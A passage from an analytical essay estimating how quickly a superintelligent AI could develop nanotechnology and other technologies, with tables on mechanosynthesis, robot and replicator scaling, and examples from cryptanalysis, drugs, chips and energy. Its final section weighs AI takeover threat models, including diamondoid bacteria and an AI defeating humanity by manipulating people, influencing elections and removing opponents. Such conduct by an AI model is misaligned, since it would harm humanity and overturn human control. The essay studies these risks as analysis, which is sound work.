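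An AI could also avoid some waiting by preparing for possible results. If a test might point to any of ten new molecules, the AI could order all ten before the test finished. This gets expensive quickly, because preparing two results ahead takes 100 molecules and three ahead takes 1,000.

### Where the time goes in atomic-scale work

CBN's experiments give the best indication of how long a round lasts. Barrera and colleagues describe most of the preparation in detail.

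| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Etch a silicon pyramid 0.2 millimetres tall, which becomes the probe | About 3 hours at the rate they measured |
| Heat the silicon sample to 650 °C to drive off gas | Several hours |
| Heat it to 1,200 °C to clean the surface | 5 minutes or more |
| Let it cool | At least 20 minutes |
| Warm the supply of molecular tools until it evaporates steadily | At least 30 minutes |
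| Deposit the tools on the silicon | 5 minutes |

The team then works at 4.4 K, which requires liquid helium. None of these steps takes very long, and the team doesn't repeat them for every reaction. One sample carries many tools, and the team can clean and reuse a probe at least a dozen times.

Checking the reactions takes time too. In the run that Barrera and colleagues describe most fully, removing one hydrogen atom took four approaches and about seven images. An AI that already knew the right depth could make one approach and take one or two images. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* suggests that spot checks and tests of the finished product may eventually replace most step-by-step inspection, a change that is probably essential for running huge numbers of tools together. But skipping inspections makes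 sense only once the reactions rarely fail.

Working faster would also reduce contamination. In a typical ultra-high vacuum, a stray molecule reaches an exposed reactive site after about 1,000 seconds (17 minutes). CBN's vacuum is at least four times better, so this would take more than an hour, and the very cold surfaces around the microscope trap much of the remaining gas.

New molecules and new instruments probably cause much longer delays. Reactions with CBN's first tool for bare silicon were so unpredictable that Blue and colleagues could aim only for structures that took about five steps or fewer. Their redesigned tool removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence, but before anyone could test it, chemists had to make a new molecule, purify it and confirm its structure. Blue and colleagues do not say how long this took, but weeks or months would be normal for an unfamiliar molecule of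 this kind.

The instruments took longer still. CBN built its own microscope head and probe holder. In Wang's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, an early investor in the project describes about fifteen years of work, much of it on vacuum systems, microscopes and molecular tools, and a $40 million contribution from the Canadian government.

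Fifteen years is a poor guide to how long a superintelligence would need, because a fairly small team was inventing the equipment during that time, and copying a working microscope is much easier than inventing one. Drexler (2015), in *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, argued that a programmable positioning device could be used for more and more kinds of chemistry, with fast cycles of experiments. This is plausible for any reaction that the existing equipment can handle, but a stage that needs a different kind of instrument would start with another slow period of construction.

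### The stages before a self-replicating factory

Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* is the most complete plan for the whole route. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in California published it in 2025, but it is dated 2008/2025, which suggests that Freitas and Merkle wrote much of it before CBN's experiments. The goal is a nanofactory, a desktop factory like Drexler's, supplied with simple gases such as propane or acetylene.

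The table groups the milestones in the two men's list of technical challenges into six stages and compares them with what CBN had published by June 2026.

| Stage | What someone must demonstrate | Progress by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reactions | Adding and removing hydrogen and placing carbon, by mechanical force alone | Hydrogen removal and carbon placement, on silicon rather than diamond |
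| Sequences | Several reactions at one site that produce a new structure | Four-carbon chains and patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms |
| Solid parts | A three-dimensional diamondoid object, then one with curved, strained walls | None |
| Assembly | Picking up finished parts, fitting them together and storing the result | None |
| Parallel work | Many tools, and later many assembly stations, operating at once | None |
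| Complete factory | A system with power, cooling and controls that can make its own components | Incomplete designs |

These stages can overlap. Researchers could practise gripping parts before they can make any, using the tiny diamond-like cages of carbon found in petroleum. Engineers could design motors and pumps years before anyone builds them. But a gripper's design may need to change once there are real parts to grip, and an array of a million tools is of little use until one tool works reliably.

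Between the second and third stages, someone would also have to find a way to reload CBN's single-use tools. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for people interested in cryonics, lists this among the missing abilities, along with automation and parallel operation. It also reports that CBN is now working on carbon groups that include hydrogen. Some of these have two different ends, so a tool would have to control which end attaches.

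Parallel work matters because a kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ carbon atoms. Even if each tool placed a million atoms a second, making a kilogram in an hour would take about 14 million billion tools. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* identifies two ways to get that many: build enormous arrays of them, or build machines that copy themselves.

Freitas once expected the whole programme to take twenty years and about $1 billion, according to Foresight Institute's *advanced nanofactories in twenty years*. It never received funding on that scale. Between 2001 and 2007, the collaboration's donated time and equipment were worth about $200,000 a year. The lack of a nanofactory today is therefore weak evidence of how long a well-funded effort would take. Freitas's twenty-year estimate is not much better evidence, because nobody had completed even the first stage when he made it.

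Experts also disagree about where to start. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, found that Drexler and the physicist Richard Jones preferred to build up from soft biological molecules, while Philip Moriarty was more enthusiastic about the microscope route. Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) adds designs such as a "molecular printer" that would position ready-made molecular blocks. An AI with enough laboratories could try all of these at once. If three routes each had an independent 50 per cent chance of working, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one worked. This would save the years otherwise lost on a route that failed, but the AI would still have to complete the stages of the successful route in order.

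### What automated laboratories have achieved

In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. In July 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University reported a system that makes quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals, in a continuously changing stream of chemicals. Earlier systems measured each reaction only after it finished. The new one took a reading about every half-second and collected at least ten times as much data.

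In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a larger project, in which GPT-5 looked for cheaper ways to make a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested about 36,000 mixtures, and the best reduced the cost by 40 per cent. The project needed only six rounds of experiments because the robots tested thousands of mixtures in each. People still prepared and loaded the ingredients, and the project tested only one protein.

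Automation can also produce mistakes faster than people notice them. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton and University College London re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. They blamed much of the error on automated analysis of the X-ray measurements. An AI that relied on results like these to build its next tools would lose more time than it had saved.

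Mechanosynthesis would gain less from this kind of automation at first, because each of CBN's microscopes works on one site at a time, while Ginkgo's robots can fill hundreds of wells on one plastic plate. Software could still run a microscope day and night, recognise failed reactions and begin the next step immediately. If a team operates its microscope for eight hours a day and spends half of that time deciding what to do, running it automatically around the clock would make the microscope six times as productive without any change to the chemistry.

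### How well AI controls robots

People or machines also have to load samples, repair pumps and assemble new equipment. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind announced an AI model of that name for controlling robots. The company also reported that, in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts with 96 per cent success.

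General-purpose language models are less reliable at this. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

A robot that fails one time in 25 is still useful in a factory where it can pick up a dropped part, but much less useful inside a vacuum system, where someone may have to open the chamber to deal with a dropped sample and spend days restoring the vacuum. Laboratories can avoid some of this difficulty by using machines built for a single job, which need far less skill than a humanoid robot. An AI could hire people to do the remaining work and tell them what to do.

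### The industrial explosion

Two researchers at Forethought argue that physical production could eventually accelerate, much as software progress might, in a three-phase "industrial explosion". They expect it to start later and run more slowly than the software feedback loop, because building a robot takes longer than copying a program.

In the first, AI directs human workers. Good instructions might double what the average worker produces, better-run companies might triple output, and the number of manual workers might double as people who had lost office jobs joined them. The researchers estimate that these changes together could raise physical output about tenfold.

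In the second phase, robots replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations that robots need. The researchers estimate that the stock of robots could at first double in about a year using current physical technology, if AI did all the thinking. One of their two calculations starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces about half the value of its buildings and equipment. If all that output were new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

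The calculation is rough. Mines and power stations usually need more equipment than factories per dollar of output, so a complete industrial system would probably grow more slowly than manufacturing alone. The researchers call their estimate tentative, and at one point put the likely doubling time at a few years.

The number of robots would grow faster as they became cheaper to make. Based on the history of other industries, the researchers expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a year.

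| Doublings of the robot stock needed to double the growth rate | Time to 1,000 times as many robots | Time to 1,000,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate never changes | 10 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

In the fastest row, the doubling time eventually falls to minutes, which is not realistic. The researchers suggest a limit of days or weeks, based on animals such as fruit flies, which can double in number in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. If the doubling time stopped falling at four days, the last figure would rise by only about six weeks.

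The third phase is nanotechnology. Smaller machines can generally copy themselves faster, so engineers would have a reason to keep shrinking them. This route to nanotechnology is slower than the one Yudkowsky describes, but it does not require an AI to get the design right with very few tests.

### How fast people could build robots

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at the early part of this process. They assumed that ordinary people run the factories, and left out robots that build robots. They imagined that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand for them almost unlimited.

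| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of production | Plausible yearly rate by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 300–500 million |

They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable, and think that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

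The first delay is the time it takes to build new factories. Tesla's Shanghai factory began trial production eight months after construction started, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is about the minimum in China. New factories elsewhere typically take two years or more, although American companies have converted existing car plants in 6 to 10 months.

Robot makers would next run short of reducers, the precise gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one important type each year. A humanoid needs six of them, so current production would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other buyers used them. Suppliers could expand, since making these gears does not require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip manufacturing.

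History suggests that urgency can speed up production, but only to a limited extent. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber, which the United States had hardly produced before, took four years to become a large industry despite enormous government spending. The rubber example is closer to nanotechnology, because engineers had to create an industry instead of enlarging one.

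Denain and Rivière expect about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Reaching 5 to 10 million three years later would mean doubling production every six to eight months, which is faster than Forethought's estimate of a year, even though people would be in charge. But the two figures measure different things. A small industry can grow fast by taking over car factories and buying parts that other companies used to buy. Once it has used up that spare capacity, it can grow only as fast as the factories, mines and power stations that supply it. Production might therefore rise very fast, slow down, and speed up again as AI improved the whole system.

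For the early stages of nanotechnology, thousands of microscopes would matter more than millions of robots. Existing companies could supply some of the microscopes, and a developer could rent time on others. But if an AI needed a new factory to make enough of them, and that factory took as long to build as the quickest car plant, the AI would be delayed by at least half a year.

### From one replicator to a kilogram

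A working replicator would remove most of this dependence on factories. Freitas describes the usual plan, in which replicators first make only copies of themselves, and then switch to useful products once there are enough replicators.

Suppose the first machine has a mass of one picogram, a trillionth of a gram, which is about the mass of a bacterium. A kilogram is 10¹⁵ times heavier. The number of doublings needed is therefore:

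log₂(10¹⁵) ≈ 50

At one doubling an hour, reaching a kilogram would take about two days, and ten more hours would produce a tonne. Even if half of all new copies failed, but nothing else went wrong, the first kilogram would take only about three and a half days.

An hour is a demanding target, though. A picogram of diamond contains about 50 billion atoms, so a machine of that mass would have to place 14 million atoms a second to copy itself in an hour. That would take at least 14 of Drexler's arms, each placing a million atoms a second without pause. The first replicator might be much slower.

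| Time to double | From one picogram to a kilogram | From one picogram to a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 days | 2.5 days |
| 1 day | 50 days | 60 days |
| 1 week | 11 months | 14 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 years | 5 years |

Nearly all the delay comes before the first replicator is built, if that machine can copy itself within hours or days. If each copy took a month, copying would also cause a serious delay, but the AI would probably avoid this by using the first few machines to build a faster model.

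The replicator might also be a whole factory. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* combines many small fabricators into one large machine that should be able to duplicate itself. A one-kilogram factory could become a tonne of factories in only ten doublings, but someone would first have to build that kilogram of working nanomachinery by another method.

After that, supplies limit growth. Making diamond from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram, so producing a kilogram an hour requires about 9 kilowatts, as much as three or four electric kettles. A tonne an hour requires 9 megawatts, and a thousand tonnes an hour requires 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine large power stations. If the machines doubled every hour, they would go from producing a kilogram an hour to a thousand tonnes an hour in 20 hours. Starting from natural gas or acetylene would reduce the energy needed,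 but the machines would then need gas deliveries.

If the machines wasted as much energy as they stored in the diamond, each kilogram of them would give off about 9 kilowatts of heat while copying itself, and a tonne would need the cooling system of a small power station. A site with a 100-megawatt electricity supply and perfectly efficient machines could make at most about 11 tonnes an hour from carbon dioxide. Beyond that rate, output would grow only as fast as the machines could build new sources of power and ways to remove the heat.

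## Which other technologies would come quickly and which slowly

In their July 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Denain and Ho argue that forecasters have studied how good AI might become but have rarely asked how hard particular technologies are to develop. They want researchers to do this in three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely. One of their examples is a probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onwards at a large fraction of the speed of light.
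2. State what the AI is like, including how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machines they can control.
3. Work out the time or the resources that such an AI would need to develop it.

Denain and Ho argue that we can estimate the maximum time a superintelligence would need to develop a technology, despite the common objection that nobody can predict what it would do. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too, so an estimate for expert-level AIs is also a maximum for smarter ones. But smarter AIs might succeed even if expert-level ones would fail, so a sceptic would need a separate argument about them.

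### Does exploratory engineering work?

The third step relies on exploratory engineering, which some people dismiss as a trick that never works. Denain and Ho answer with examples. In 1903 the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out how much speed a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ ÷ m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, *vₑ* is the speed of the exhaust, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the rocket's mass before and after the burn. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start out about 8.5 times heavier than it ends up. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, it would have to be 12,000 times heavier. Tsiolkovsky could therefore choose the right kind of fuel 41 years before any rocket reached space. The writer Arthur C. Clarke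 described communications satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed.

Denain and Ho admit they picked these examples to make their point, and that the record might look much worse if anyone could list the failures. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke were right about what was possible, but their calculations didn't show when it would happen, and one idea took twice as long as the other to be realized. Drexler published *Nanosystems* in 1992, and 34 years later nobody can tell whether he was right.

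### Four properties that set the pace

Technologies differ in how easy it is to check a result, how long an experiment takes, how much equipment the work needs, and whose permission it requires. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Technology | How to check a result | Time for one experiment | Equipment | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program checks the proof | None needed | Computers | None |
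| Code-breaking | A program runs the attack | Seconds to days | Computers | None, except to attack real systems |
| Finding a drug | Laboratory tests | Days to weeks | A biology laboratory | Little |
| Testing a drug | Comparing groups of patients | Months to years | Hospitals | Regulators, ethics committees, volunteers |
| Slowing ageing | Comparing illness and deaths | Years | Hospitals | The same as for other drugs |
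| Designing a chip | Simulation | Hours to weeks | Computers | None |
| Making a better kind of chip | Measuring finished chips | About three months | Factories costing billions of dollars | Governments and a few suppliers |
| Solar power | Measuring output and wear | Hours for output, up to a year for wear | Factories and mines | Landowners and grid operators |
| Brain emulation | Comparing behaviour with the original's | Months or more | Vast numbers of microscopes | The person scanned, ethics committees |
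| Interstellar probes | Waiting for a signal | More than eight years | An industry in space | Governments |

An AI gains most where it can check its guesses quickly, because it can then try many wrong ones on the way to a right one. If one guess in a thousand is right, finding one takes about 17 minutes on average when each check takes a second, but 250 years when each check takes three months and only one can run at a time.

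### Mathematics and code-breaking

Mathematics has the fewest obstacles, and AI advanced very fast there in 2026, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Anthropic had reported earlier that year that Claude could not prove it.

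Few people expected this so soon. Superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, before the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. OpenAI had also written its whole Navier–Stokes solution in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

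Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. An AI might likewise design a molecular factory that no person could understand. But no program can certify a machine as Lean certifies a proof, so engineers would still have to build and test it.

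Code-breaking has the same advantage as mathematics. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, argue that it suits AI unusually well because a short program can check immediately whether an attack works, while biologists wait for slow laboratory experiments. Their AI agents produced thirteen practical results against weakened versions of two standard algorithms. One result solved a public challenge that had gone unsolved for fifteen years, by finding two messages with the same digital fingerprint. The models cost less than $1,000 to run, not counting the computing for the attacks. The challenge used six rounds of scrambling, while the full standard uses 24 and remains unbroken.

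AI has also found weaknesses in complete systems. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had worked largely alone for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, puts the cost of the computing at around $100,000. The discovery reduced the work of recovering a secret key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme from the American standards process.

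Google DeepMind's agents, working with human cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys in 1024-bit RSA, an old version of a widely used encryption system. Kovacs (2026) also reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more are still secure.

Replacing a broken cipher takes far longer than breaking it, which is one reason people dispute how much of this work to publish. Designing and standardising a new cipher takes five to ten years, according to Liu and colleagues, and everyone then has to install it. The United States approved its first standards for encryption that resists quantum computers in August 2024, but federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to the new encryption, and until the end of 2031 for digital signatures (Grover, Haile and colleagues, 2026,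 *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*).

### Finding a drug and testing it

In biology, an AI can work quickly when the measurements already exist. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does, according to Hunt (2026), *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

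The discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI can make such discoveries without people, but better evidence about speed. The search took less than a day, whereas finding out what the enzymes do requires laboratory experiments.

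Drug development also has fast and slow stages. AI can already propose molecules, as GPT-6's protein designs show, and a laboratory can test within days or weeks whether they bind. Trials in people are slower. Doctors usually give a new drug to a few dozen people to check its safety, then to a few hundred patients to find a dose that seems to work, and then to thousands to compare it with the existing treatment. Only about one in ten drugs that enter these trials is approved.

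Better drugs would shorten the process less than one might expect. Suppose AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two. Companies would need to test two drugs for each approval instead of ten. If they had been testing the ten at the same time, this would save a lot of money but very little time. It would save years only for diseases where researchers have had to see one drug fail before knowing what to try next.

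An AI could also find volunteers faster, write the applications and spot early signs of failure. But a trial that tests whether a cancer drug prevents relapse within two years would still take at least two years, because researchers have to wait to see whether patients' tumours return.

### Why ageing would take longer to treat

A drug against ageing is a harder case, because the benefit builds up so slowly. Among adults, the yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years. Suppose a drug halved the speed of ageing, so that the risk doubled every sixteen years instead. After *t* years of treatment, the risk for people taking the drug, as a fraction of everyone else's, would be:

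2^(−t/16)

After one year their risk would be only 4 per cent lower, and after five years 19 per cent lower. The table shows how many people a trial would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in deaths by the usual statistical standard, if everyone starts at about age 70 with a 2 per cent yearly risk of death and half take the drug.

| Length of trial | People needed |
|---|---|
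| 1 year | About 3 million |
| 5 years | About 20,000 |
| 10 years | About 2,000 |

A powerful AI could organise a trial of three million people, but few regulators would let that many healthy people take an unproven drug. A drug that repaired existing damage would show its effect sooner than one that only slowed further damage.

Instead of waiting for deaths, researchers could also measure something in the blood that predicts death. An AI might find such a measure quickly in stored samples from people whom doctors have followed for decades. But a measure that predicts death in untreated people may mislead in treated ones, since a drug can change the measure without lengthening life. Someone would still have to follow treated people for years to find out whether the drug works, though doctors and patients might start using it widely well before then.

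### Computer chips

New chip designs could come quickly. Engineers can simulate a circuit reliably because chipmakers have already measured how its transistors behave, so an AI could try many layouts without making any of them.

Inventing a better way to make transistors is much slower. An advanced chip passes through more than a thousand processing steps, and a batch spends about three months in the factory. If an AI needed ten batches, each planned from the results of the last, the work would take two and a half years. Engineers already shorten this by running only the steps they want to test, and an AI would do more of that, but some faults appear only in finished chips. A new factory takes years to build, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. ASML could delay an AI's project by refusing to supply these machines, and the governments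 that control its exports could delay it by blocking their sale.

### Energy

Denain and Ho know of only one public estimate of the kind they want, by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* calculates how long a solar power system would take to produce the energy needed to build another, if robots did all the work. Existing solar panels take about a year.

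Most of the material in those panels protects them outdoors for decades. Binder designed a system whose panels last only one year and are made mostly of thin plastic film. It includes batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. Building the system takes about 0.9 megajoules of energy for each watt of average output. One watt supplies that much in 900,000 seconds, so the system generates as much energy as it took to build in a little over ten days.

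The factories also take energy and time to build. Binder estimates that the system could double in size every 16 days, taking into account the factories and delays in the supply of materials. Other versions of the design double in about ten days to a month. At 16 days per doubling, one gigawatt of solar power would grow to 18,000 gigawatts, his figure for the world's current power use, in about seven and a half months.

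The calculation estimates how fast people or robots could build the system once the technology exists, not how long an AI would take to develop that technology. Binder allows for "decades of engineering advances", and his design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Checking that a panel lasts a year could take up to a year, although engineers can speed up wear with heat and moisture.

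The whole economy would probably grow more slowly than its power supply. Robots and chips need longer supply chains than solar panels do, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks they could be a tighter limit on growth. Using data on American industry, Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. At that pace, the same growth in power would take 14 years.

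Binder's calculations of how fast robots could build something also leave out whether anyone would let them. By his figures, 18,000 gigawatts would need about 0.3 per cent of the world's land, an area slightly larger than California, and somebody owns or governs nearly all of it. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about his series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because the likelihood depends partly on whether people would permit the construction.

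Molecular machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would face the same physical limits, so Binder expects their energy supply to double in weeks as well. If they used all their power where and when they generated it, the supply might double in several days. Once the machines outgrew existing power supplies, these rates would limit their growth.

### Brain emulation

Brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. Scanning is mainly a problem of scale. In 2025 an American project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, which a small group of electron microscopes had taken about six months to image. A human brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so the same microscopes would need about 600,000 years. A million such groups could finish in about seven months. Brain emulation therefore depends on an industrial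 explosion to build that many microscopes, or on a much faster kind of microscope.

A complete map might still not be enough. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but decades later they could not reproduce its behaviour from the wiring alone. The map does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes. An AI could work on worms and flies while the microscopes were being built. Checking the final result would be harder than for any other technology in the table except the probes. People could compare the copy's memories and habits with the original's, but they have no agreed test of how closely the two must match.

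### Interstellar probes

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) studied whether people could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, turn half of it into more solar collectors and put these in orbit around the sun. The new collectors send back power for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that material takes five years to become a working collector, and calculate that the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

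The total depends mostly on the five-year delay. If an AI cut that delay to one year and the other figures stayed the same, a rough calculation gives a total of about nine years instead of 31. Thinking faster would help the AI only if it found ways to shorten the mining, manufacturing and transport.

Once the collectors surrounded the sun, six hours of their output would be enough to launch the probes. But this assumes that the self-copying machine in each probe weighs only 30 grams, a figure Armstrong and Sandberg chose partly by comparison with an acorn. With a 500-tonne machine, based on a cautious design from 1980, the launch would take up to 11,400 years. Advanced nanotechnology is one of the few proposed ways to make the machine so small.

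Armstrong and Sandberg write that showing a machine to be compatible with known physics is the easy part, and that estimating when anyone could build it is "a far more subtle task". They assume only that self-copying machines and AI will be available within the next few millennia. The 31 years start after that, so the study doesn't support Cotra's forecast of near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after superhuman AI takes over research.

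An AI could test an interstellar probe's engines and shields inside the solar system, but testing the whole mission would be very slow. The nearest star is 4.25 light years away. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take 8.5 years to arrive, and its first message would take another 4.25 years to reach Earth.

### A worked estimate for nanotechnology

Applying Denain and Ho's steps to nanotechnology shows which unknowns matter. Suppose the goal is a desktop system that makes and assembles copies of all its own molecular parts, using purified chemicals, mains electricity and ordinary pumps supplied from outside. This goal excludes machines that could survive outdoors.

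Suppose also that the AI consists of a million copies, each as good as the best human experts. They have as many of CBN's microscopes as they can use, with technicians or robots to run them, and they get any permission they need.

The stages roughly follow Freitas and Merkle's plan for a nanofactory, starting from what CBN could do in June 2026. Every number in this table is an assumption. A round means designing, making and testing something. The thinking time is the time still needed when the copies divide the work as well as they can.

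| Stage | Rounds | Thinking per round at human speed | Physical work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough reliable reactions, with reloadable tools | 10 | 2 months | 1 month |
| Solid parts | 8 | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| Fitting parts together | 6 | 3 months | 2 months |
| Many tools working at once | 6 | 4 months | 3 months |
| A complete system that copies itself | 6 | 6 months | 4 months |

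At human speed, the 36 rounds take 122 months of thinking and 76 months of physical work, or 16.5 years in all. If the AIs think 100 times faster, the thinking takes 37 days but the physical work still takes 76 months, so the project takes 6.4 years, which is only 2.6 times faster.

The next table shows the total when one assumption changes and the others stay fixed.

| Assumption changed | Human speed, halved | Human speed, doubled | 100 times faster, halved | 100 times faster, doubled |
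|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 8.3 years | 33 years | 3.2 years | 12.9 years |
| Physical work per round | 13.3 years | 22.8 years | 3.3 years | 12.8 years |
| Thinking per round | 11.4 years | 26.7 years | 6.4 years | 6.5 years |

The number of rounds affects the answer most at both speeds, because every round adds thinking and physical work. For the faster AI, how long the physical work takes matters almost as much, and the amount of thinking hardly matters.

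The number of rounds is also the hardest of the three to guess. If every design worked the first time, there would be only five rounds, and the faster AI would finish in about a year. If each stage needed ten times as many rounds as in the table, the same AI would take 64 years. People who disagree about whether nanotechnology is a few years or many decades away may therefore be disagreeing about how often new designs would fail.

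The estimate treats speed and the number of rounds as separate, but faster thinking would probably reduce the number of rounds. An AI thinking 100 times faster than people has more than eight years of thinking time during one month of physical work, and it would use some of that time to avoid failures. If the other assumptions are right, the 6.4-year estimate is therefore more likely to be too long than the 16.5-year estimate for human speed. The 6.4-year estimate could still be too short, because the table includes no time for inventing new instruments or waiting for permission.

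Even five successful rounds would take almost a year, because they include 11.5 months of physical work. If the physical work took three days per round, more than twenty times faster than the average for those five, the faster AI would finish in about three weeks. Finishing in weeks would therefore require designs that almost never fail and a laboratory much faster than the one assumed here.

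## What the answer changes for AI risk and preparation

People argue about how fast an AI could build nanotechnology partly because nanotechnology appears in a well-known argument that AI could kill everyone. If that argument depends on nanotechnology coming quickly, doubts about the timing also cast doubt on the danger.

### Does the case for catastrophe need nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky says an advanced AI would be dangerous even if nanotechnology were slow to develop. He offers the nanotechnology scenario only as a lower bound on what such an AI could do. If a person can think of a way for an AI to defeat humanity, a far more capable AI can think of it too, and probably of a better one.

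But the diamondoid bacteria scenario sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if it would work. If nobody can build the bacteria, the argument rests on a more general expectation that a superintelligence would win even if we can't predict how. People often explain this with chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a champion without being able to predict a single move. But chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI with no factories or army is more like a champion who starts without a queen and both rooks, and skill can make up for only so much. Fast nanotechnology was important to the argument because it would quickly give the AI the physical means it lacked.

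Another objection is that nanotechnology makes the case for AI risk less believable. *For FAI*, a post from about 2013 on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. Its writer had worked in materials science and already accepted that a superhuman AI could take control of the world, but thought molecular nanotechnology was less likely than superhuman AI. A story with both therefore had to be less likely than a story with AI alone. According to the post, physicists who heard the nanotechnology story first might dismiss the whole subject as science fiction, and the writer admitted to probably being someone who would have done the same.

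The writer thought an AI could gain power by ordinary means, such as manipulating people, influencing elections, making allies and defeating opponents. A commenter replied that nanotechnology was just one of a dozen examples, at least one of which would probably work.

The less promising the other routes are, the more the argument loses without nanotechnology. Suppose the nanotechnology route has a 30 per cent chance of working and the other routes together have an independent 60 per cent chance. The AI would then have a 72 per cent chance of succeeding, or 60 per cent if nanotechnology were impossible. But if the other routes together had only a 10 per cent chance, ruling out nanotechnology would cut the total from 37 per cent to 10. People who think humanity could stop an AI that had only existing technology should therefore care a great deal about how fast nanotechnology would come.

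### If nanotechnology takes decades

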